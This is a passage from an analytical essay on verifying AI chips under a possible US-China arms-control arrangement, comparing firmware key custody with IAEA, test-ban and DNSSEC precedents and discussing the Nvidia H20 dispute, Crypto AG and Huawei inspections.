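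States accepted IAEA inspections by treaty, and no company had to give the agency control of its products. The IAEA's authority grew in stages, from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. According to Baker, the early version of this state-wide system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The strongest version in wide use has had no known major failures, although Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations.

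An agency for AI chips could have the same weakness. Even if it authenticated 98,700 enrolled GPUs perfectly, it would learn nothing about the 1,000 that inspectors never found. The IAEA finds secret nuclear sites partly through tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share, and a chip agency would probably have to rely on such tips too.

### Signed data from test-ban stations

The organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the arrangement most like chip attestation. It gathers data from a worldwide network of sensor stations (300, according to Baker) that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions. Many of these stations are in states that might want to hide a test, and local institutions usually operate them.

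The organization needs to know that the host hasn't altered the data, and the host needs to know that the equipment isn't sending out anything else, such as military secrets. The station therefore sends its data in readable form with a digital signature, so the host can read everything but can't change anything without being detected. Encrypting the data would also protect it from the host, but the host couldn't see what was leaving its territory.

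Commercial manufacturers supply most of the sensors and recording equipment. The private signing key stays in protected equipment at the station, and the organization certifies the matching public key. Member states can receive the data and check it themselves without relying on the organization. An agency for AI chips could likewise let every member state verify the chips' reports, at least where they contain no commercial secrets.

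Signing data doesn't stop a host from withholding it. In August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped transmitting in the days after a deadly explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, so its organization can't yet carry out the on-site inspections the treaty provides for. An operator of AI chips could also stop sending data, so the agency would need to set in advance how long it would wait before sending inspectors.

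The test-ban network can also check its stations against each other, because the waves from a large explosion reach stations in many countries. A false signal from one station would conflict with its neighbors' readings. Nothing outside a data center records a GPU's calculations in this way, so the agency would have to install power meters or network taps to get an independent second reading.

### None of them could stop a product from running

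| | Root zone | IAEA | Test-ban stations | AI chips under an agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the equipment | Commercial makers of security modules | Companies and national laboratories | Mostly commercial manufacturers | The chip vendor |
| Who holds the private keys | ICANN, with outside officers at ceremonies | Signing devices in sealed cases | Protected equipment at each station | The agency for firmware and certificates; each chip for its own reports |
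| How authority moved | The US government ended its contract; ICANN kept the key | States accepted inspections by treaty | States agreed to host stations | From the vendor, during the product's life |
| What a refusal by the key holder would do | Signed lookups would eventually fail | Inspectors would lose data | Analysts would lose data | Chips could go without updates or stop working |

The root key comes closest to controlling a product. Wessels and Arends warned that, from October 11, any resolver that checked signatures but lacked KSK-2024 would fail to look up names. To its users, much of the internet would seem to be down. But the resolver's software would keep running. Its administrator could install the new key in a file or turn off the checks, whereas a GPU's owner can't edit the chip's boot ROM.

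The IAEA reports any violation it finds to governments, which decide what to do. It has no signing key that could shut down a reactor. The test-ban organization has even less direct power, since it supplies data and analysis and leaves the judgment to its member states.

All three are precedents for verification authority, but the precedents for firmware signing are companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which decide what software their customers' machines will accept. An agency that took over this power would be the first international body to control whether a mass-market product could get new software. Such an agency is still possible, but states would have no record of how a body with this power behaves in a crisis.

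Mistakes would also be more expensive. If a test-ban station fails, analysts can use data from nearby stations while engineers repair it. An agency that revoked the wrong firmware key could permanently disable billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Should the verifier be a rival state or a third party?

The footnote by Baker and colleagues about transferring the vendor's authority refers only to a "chosen Verifier", which could be an international agency or the rival state itself. Nuclear arms control has used both arrangements. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's arsenals directly. Under some treaties they used only satellites and presumably spies, while under others they also declared their weapons and inspected each other's sites. The IAEA checks most other states as a third party.

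When only two states matter, a bilateral arrangement is simpler because neither has to trust a new institution and each can use its own experts and intelligence. Baker and colleagues write that states may be able to gather national intelligence unilaterally, but that third parties find it harder to verify. For example, an American satellite image might convince the US government but not an agency's Brazilian or Indian inspectors.

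The better arrangement depends on the power in question. Two rivals can each run their own verifier for the same chips, with separate registers and lists of approved firmware. They can't divide firmware signing this way because a chip runs only one version of its firmware at a time. They would need a shared key or two signatures.

Direct verification also requires states to let a rival's inspectors into data centers that hold valuable models. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, and they recommend technology that lets inspectors check claims without seeing the underlying data. It would matter less who the inspectors were if that technology worked well. Otherwise, states might prefer inspectors from a neutral body, though spies would have a strong incentive to target a body that inspected everyone.

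A third party makes more sense as more states join. If 20 members all inspected one another, inspections would have to cover 190 pairs of states, and many members would not have the laboratories to examine a chip. Smaller states might also resent an agreement in which two great powers approved everyone's firmware.

However, a third party concentrates power. Baker and colleagues count this among the dangers of verification in general, and urge particular caution with mechanisms that can also enforce rules. Among other safeguards, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That safeguard applies much more to firmware signing than to keeping a register, because new firmware can slow or stop a chip.

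A mixed arrangement seems best to start with. An agency could organize inspections and maintain a common register, while the major powers ran their own verifiers and kept their own copies of the register. If the states later decided to move firmware signing from vendors, they could split the signing key among themselves instead of giving the agency the whole key.

### What exists in late 2026?

No international body appears to have a mandate to hold AI chips' keys. The newest proposals are much more general. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That oversight could eventually include a register of chips, but this would go far beyond what Guterres called for.

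Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The alerts might be a useful start on incident response. But neither the United States nor China signed, and it is their distrust of each other's chips that makes an agency worth considering. Their own talks on AI have not produced an agency either.

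The practical starting point may be much smaller than an agency with signing keys. According to Baker, all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements followed weaker ones. He recommends building an initial, incomplete system for AI with the legal authority to expand quickly. For chips, this could be a few laboratories in different countries that enrol volunteers' GPUs, publish matching registers and practise approving firmware. The laboratories would not need a vendor's private key for this, but they would need source code to judge the firmware.

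Guterres's one-year timetable would be very fast for anything more. The US government took two and a half years to give up its supervision of the root zone, and no one had to hand over a key in that transfer.

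## Would rival states accept chips first rooted in another country?

A government might refuse to rely on a foreign chip even if the vendor no longer controlled its keys, because the vendor would still have designed it. No government is known to have faced this choice with a re-rooted AI chip. The closest evidence is how governments have treated foreign chips, telecoms equipment and cipher machines that the supplier still controlled.

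### The H20 dispute

Nvidia developed the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2023, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. The US government banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip. It asked for an explanation and "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator published no test of an H20. It pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature (English text in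 Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. David Reber, its head of security, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had meanwhile published a commentary calling on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure, but nobody knows how to provide such proof for a large, closed chip.

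The regulator may have had other motives. Chen points out in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington approved H20 exports. Chinese chipmakers also stood to gain if customers avoided Nvidia.

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

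A year later, Beijing relaxed its position on the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could ask to buy some if they explained how many they needed and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

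The trade then stopped from the American side. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, despite having US permission. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 80,000 GPUs. (Kress took over after Jensen Huang had to leave the post, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200*. On the day of her statement, Nvidia also announced a committee to oversee its compliance with national security rules and export controls.)

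China's government warned about backdoors but still let private companies buy the chips in limited numbers. A government that feared a remote shutdown would do this to limit the damage, but one that mainly wanted to protect its own chipmakers would do much the same. It's therefore hard to tell from the purchases how worried Chinese officials are, though they do show that a state can accept a rival's chips for some uses and refuse them for others. An arms-control agreement would probably have to cover the most sensitive data centers, where China's guidance was strictest.

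### Crypto AG

Many governments have trusted foreign security hardware and regretted it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries over several decades. In 2020, *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

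So that they could read customers' messages, the two services had the company sell many of its customers machines with weakened algorithms. Choosing their own keys didn't protect these customers, because the weakness was in the algorithm. A re-rooted chip could have the same problem, because the agency would control the keys but the vendor would have designed everything that uses them.

The flaws were also hard to recognize. According to the *Post*, the designers wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like ordinary errors if found. Argentina became suspicious of its machines after the Falklands War in 1982. One of the company's mathematicians, who was working with the CIA, flew to Buenos Aires and told officials that the Americans had broken only an older speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

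The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, because they suspected the company had ties to the West. It mostly deceived countries that were less able to check the machines or build their own. The same split could appear with AI chips. Smaller states might accept an agency's assurance because they have no better choice, while China and the United States would insist on their own evidence.

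The Crypto AG case is weaker evidence against open designs, because the company kept its designs secret and its customers relied on its experts to explain them. If rival states had been able to study the algorithms for years, some might have found the weaknesses.

### Spying, shutdown and false reports

Governments have at least three separate fears about a rival's chips, and moving the keys does more about some of them than others.

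| Fear | What re-rooting removes | What could still go wrong | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip leaks data to the rival | The vendor's power to install spying firmware | Hidden circuits, undiscovered bugs | Isolating the data center from outside networks |
| The rival switches the chip off | The vendor's power to install disabling firmware or revoke certificates | A hidden trigger, an end to security fixes, misuse by the agency | Vetoes over firmware, a supply of domestic chips |
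| The chip gives false reports about its work | The vendor's power to certify fake chips or install lying firmware | Dishonest circuits or startup code, stolen device keys | Measurements from outside the chip |

To spy through a backdoor in a GPU, a foreign intelligence service needs a way to get the data out. Even a perfect backdoor is of little use to it if the building has no outside connection, or if the owner controls all the equipment that connects it. Most commercial data centers can't disconnect completely because they serve customers over the internet, but their owners can decide which machines may send data out, and they don't need anyone's firmware key to do so.

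A shutdown is harder to prevent by isolation, because the chip only has to receive a signal, which could even be a particular sequence of numbers in an AI model that the owner loads onto it. Re-rooting blocks the more obvious route, a firmware update from the vendor. It probably answers the fear of a shutdown best, provided that the state can also block the agency's updates. Otherwise China would have exchanged a possible American off switch for one that a majority of the agency's members could use.

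False reports are the hardest problem, because a chip can produce them without communicating with its designer. It only has to contain a function that makes forbidden work look permitted. Under an arms-control agreement, the people running the chip may also want false reports, whereas nobody wants their own chips to leak secrets or stop working. China would therefore fear false reports mainly from Nvidia chips in American data centers, and the United States from Huawei chips in Chinese ones.

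This last fear will matter more as the two countries come to use different chips. Nvidia's withdrawal leaves Chinese companies more dependent on domestic chips, while American companies use very few Chinese ones. The spying and shutdown fears would still matter for Nvidia chips already in China, including smuggled ones, and for third countries that buy from either side. But the main question between Washington and Beijing would be whether each could believe reports from chips it had neither designed nor bought.

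### Trusting Huawei, and giving up leverage

The United States would probably be at least as suspicious of a re-rooted Huawei chip as China would be of an Nvidia one. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. American officials have long cited China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

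An American inspector checking an Ascend chip in a Chinese data center would have to consider that its designer, its operator and often its manufacturer are all subject to the Chinese government. A Chinese inspector in an American data center would be in a slightly better position because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, though that might not reassure Beijing much, given Taiwan's close ties to Washington.

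Even if both governments believed that re-rooting worked, they might not want it. Control over another country's computers is useful in a dispute, and American officials have been fairly open about wanting China to depend on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. The US government also now benefits, through the Fleet Intelligence audits, from Nvidia's power to vouch for chips. An international agency with the same power would have no duty to help enforce American export controls.

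China would give up a smaller advantage today, since Nvidia has almost certainly sold far more AI chips abroad than Huawei. But Huawei's foreign sales may grow, and Beijing may not want to give up control of those future chips in advance. Chinese state media and commentators noted in July 2026 that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Some of those countries could become customers for Chinese chips.

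There is a decent argument that the United States should trade this leverage away while it is still worth something. Nvidia no longer ships to China, and the chips it has already sold there are aging. The Chinese commentators expected further American restrictions to speed up self-sufficiency, which would make Nvidia's keys even less valuable. Using the leverage would also be expensive, because every other foreign customer would have a reason to buy elsewhere if Washington ever had Nvidia disable a country's GPUs.

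A simultaneous exchange would be easier to accept than a one-sided concession. Nvidia and Huawei could hand over the same powers on the same day, starting with a small number of chips. The exchange would still be unequal because the two companies' deployed chips differ in number and quality, so the US and Chinese governments would probably need to trade something else as well.

### Can an open design earn a rival's trust?

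Under the flexHEG proposal, rival states would jointly design and vet the small security processor next to the GPU, so that neither has to take the other's word for it or trust the other's whole GPU. The processor doesn't need to be fast, so factories could make it with an older process, on which microscope inspection works fairly well. Both states have access to factories that can make such chips, so each could produce its own copies from the shared design.

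This is a strong answer for the security processor, but the GPU next to it would still be a rival's closed product. If the security processor relied on data from the GPU, the rival could build the GPU to send false data. A tamper-proof case wouldn't help because the flaw would have been inside from the start. The designers would have to give the open processor control over something the GPU needs, such as its network connection or power supply.

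Baker and colleagues consider an untrusted designer a severe problem, but think it may be solvable with design reviews, inspections of sample chips, and devices outside the chip.

Their best argument is that no single method has to be perfect. Suppose that each of their six layers of verification had only a 50% chance of catching a large violation. If the layers were fully independent, the chance of evading all six would be:

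0.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6%

With the on-chip layer removed completely, it would be about 3.1%. This calculation assumes that the layers are independent, which is optimistic because a government that plans to cheat would try to defeat several at once. But the example shows why a state could rationally join an agreement while placing almost no trust in a rival's chips.

Chinese objections concern reliance on American chips in general. In December 2024, after new American export controls, several Chinese industry associations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. They were at least partly worried that Washington would cut off the supply, which re-rooting can't prevent. In September 2025, Wei Shaojun, a vice president of that association and a professor at Tsinghua University, urged Asian countries to stop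 relying on Nvidia's GPUs and develop their own AI technology.

Reber objects from the industry's side to controls built into chips. He argues that hard-coded controls with a single point of failure are a bad idea whoever holds them, because hackers and hostile states would try to take them over. This applies to an agency's firmware key as much as to a secret kill switch, although he was arguing against controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, and an agency's powers would be public. Nvidia already has a signing key for its GPUs' firmware, so transferring it wouldn't create a new point of failure, but adding a remote shutdown or an expiring license would.

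None of these critics was discussing a chip that had revoked its vendor's keys, but their case can be extended to one. The designer has years to hide a flaw and knows where it is, while inspectors have perhaps months to find it. A government that misses the flaw may never learn of its mistake, as many of Crypto AG's customers didn't. Officials would take the blame if they approved a rival's chip and something went wrong, but they can defend a refusal as caution.

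The longest experiment in vetting a rival's equipment supports some of this pessimism. In 2010, Huawei opened a center in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearances examined the equipment and source code the company supplied for British telecoms networks. Huawei paid for the center, and a board led by British officials later oversaw it.

In 2018, the board reported that it could offer only limited assurance, partly because staff could not confirm that the source code they had read would produce the software running in the networks. In 2019, the board reported further serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering and not to sabotage by the Chinese state. In 2020, the British government ordered the removal of Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and British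 officials no longer thought they could vouch for its future products.

Britain accepted a rival's equipment under inspection for about a decade, which is more than the strongest sceptics would predict. But the inspections never produced high confidence, and a third country's sanctions helped end the arrangement. The case is an imperfect test of flexHEG, because Huawei had not designed its products for inspection. With an open design and a build process that gives identical results every time, the inspectors could at least have matched the source code to the software.

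The sceptics are probably right about today's closed GPUs in military and intelligence work, where neither government has much reason to take the risk. Their case is weaker for commercial data centers. China has approved Nvidia chips for commercial use without a transfer of keys, so it might well accept more of them if Nvidia lost its signing power.

### Arrangements that need less trust

Each country could keep its own chips and let the other inspect them. China would run Huawei chips under Huawei's keys, and the United States would run Nvidia chips under Nvidia's. Neither would have to fear a rival's backdoor or off switch in its chips. The inspectors would give little weight to the chips' own reports and rely on network taps, power meters and other retrofitted devices.

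The host would then fear spying by those devices instead, as it does with the test-ban stations, and signed output that the host can read would help here too. This arrangement needs the least trust in a rival's chips and no transfer of keys, but it requires more inspectors and more access to sensitive sites.

Requiring both governments to sign firmware would suit chips that one side has sold to the other, or to a third country. Neither government could quietly install new firmware, which would ease fears of spying and shutdown. The requirement would not protect against hidden circuits, and either government could block a security fix. A Chinese company with Nvidia GPUs would benefit greatly, because Beijing could keep firmware it had already examined and reject anything new. But Washington would lose the ability to change those chips without Beijing's consent, so it would want something in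 return.

Two rivals could also build the checking hardware together. American and Russian nuclear laboratories worked together on a device for measuring plutonium. It used pass or fail lights to show inspectors whether an object met agreed criteria, and hid the detailed measurements that the host didn't want them to see. A Russian laboratory built a version with American support and demonstrated it in 2009. This shows that rivals can develop such equipment together, but no treaty has used the device, so it isn't evidence that they would rely on it.

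For AI chips, the two sides could agree on a design, have one of them manufacture the devices, and let the other choose half at random to take apart. The remaining half would go into service. If the manufacturer had tampered with *k* devices, the chance that all of them escaped inspection would be at most:

(1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>

For ten devices, that is less than one in a thousand. The inspectors would have to recognize the tampering, which is much more realistic for a small device made with an old process than for a GPU. They would also have to stop the host from swapping devices afterward.

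If the governments can't agree on a common device, each could install its own next to the same machines. A violation would go unnoticed only if the inspecting country's device failed or someone deceived it. Neither country would have to trust its rival's equipment, but either could fake an alarm to justify an intrusive inspection. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to settle conflicting readings, perhaps by examining the stored data together.

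For the United States and China, separate chips with outside inspection look like the most realistic starting point. The market is already moving that way, and neither government would have to surrender a key. Shared signatures make more sense for Nvidia chips already in China and for countries that buy chips from both countries.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign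 ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). An international agency that signed chip firmware would be hard to reconcile with that position. A direct arrangement between the two governments might be easier, since Kratsios also said that the United States was committed to diplomacy on the subject.

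When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). In the same account, Trump listed super intelligence among the areas for more cooperation, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. But Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

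A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

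No published text from either summit appears to cover chip keys, firmware signing or attestation. Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. The theft of a firmware signing key for a widely used AI chip could plausibly count as such an incident, and the two governments could warn each other of it without either handing over a key.
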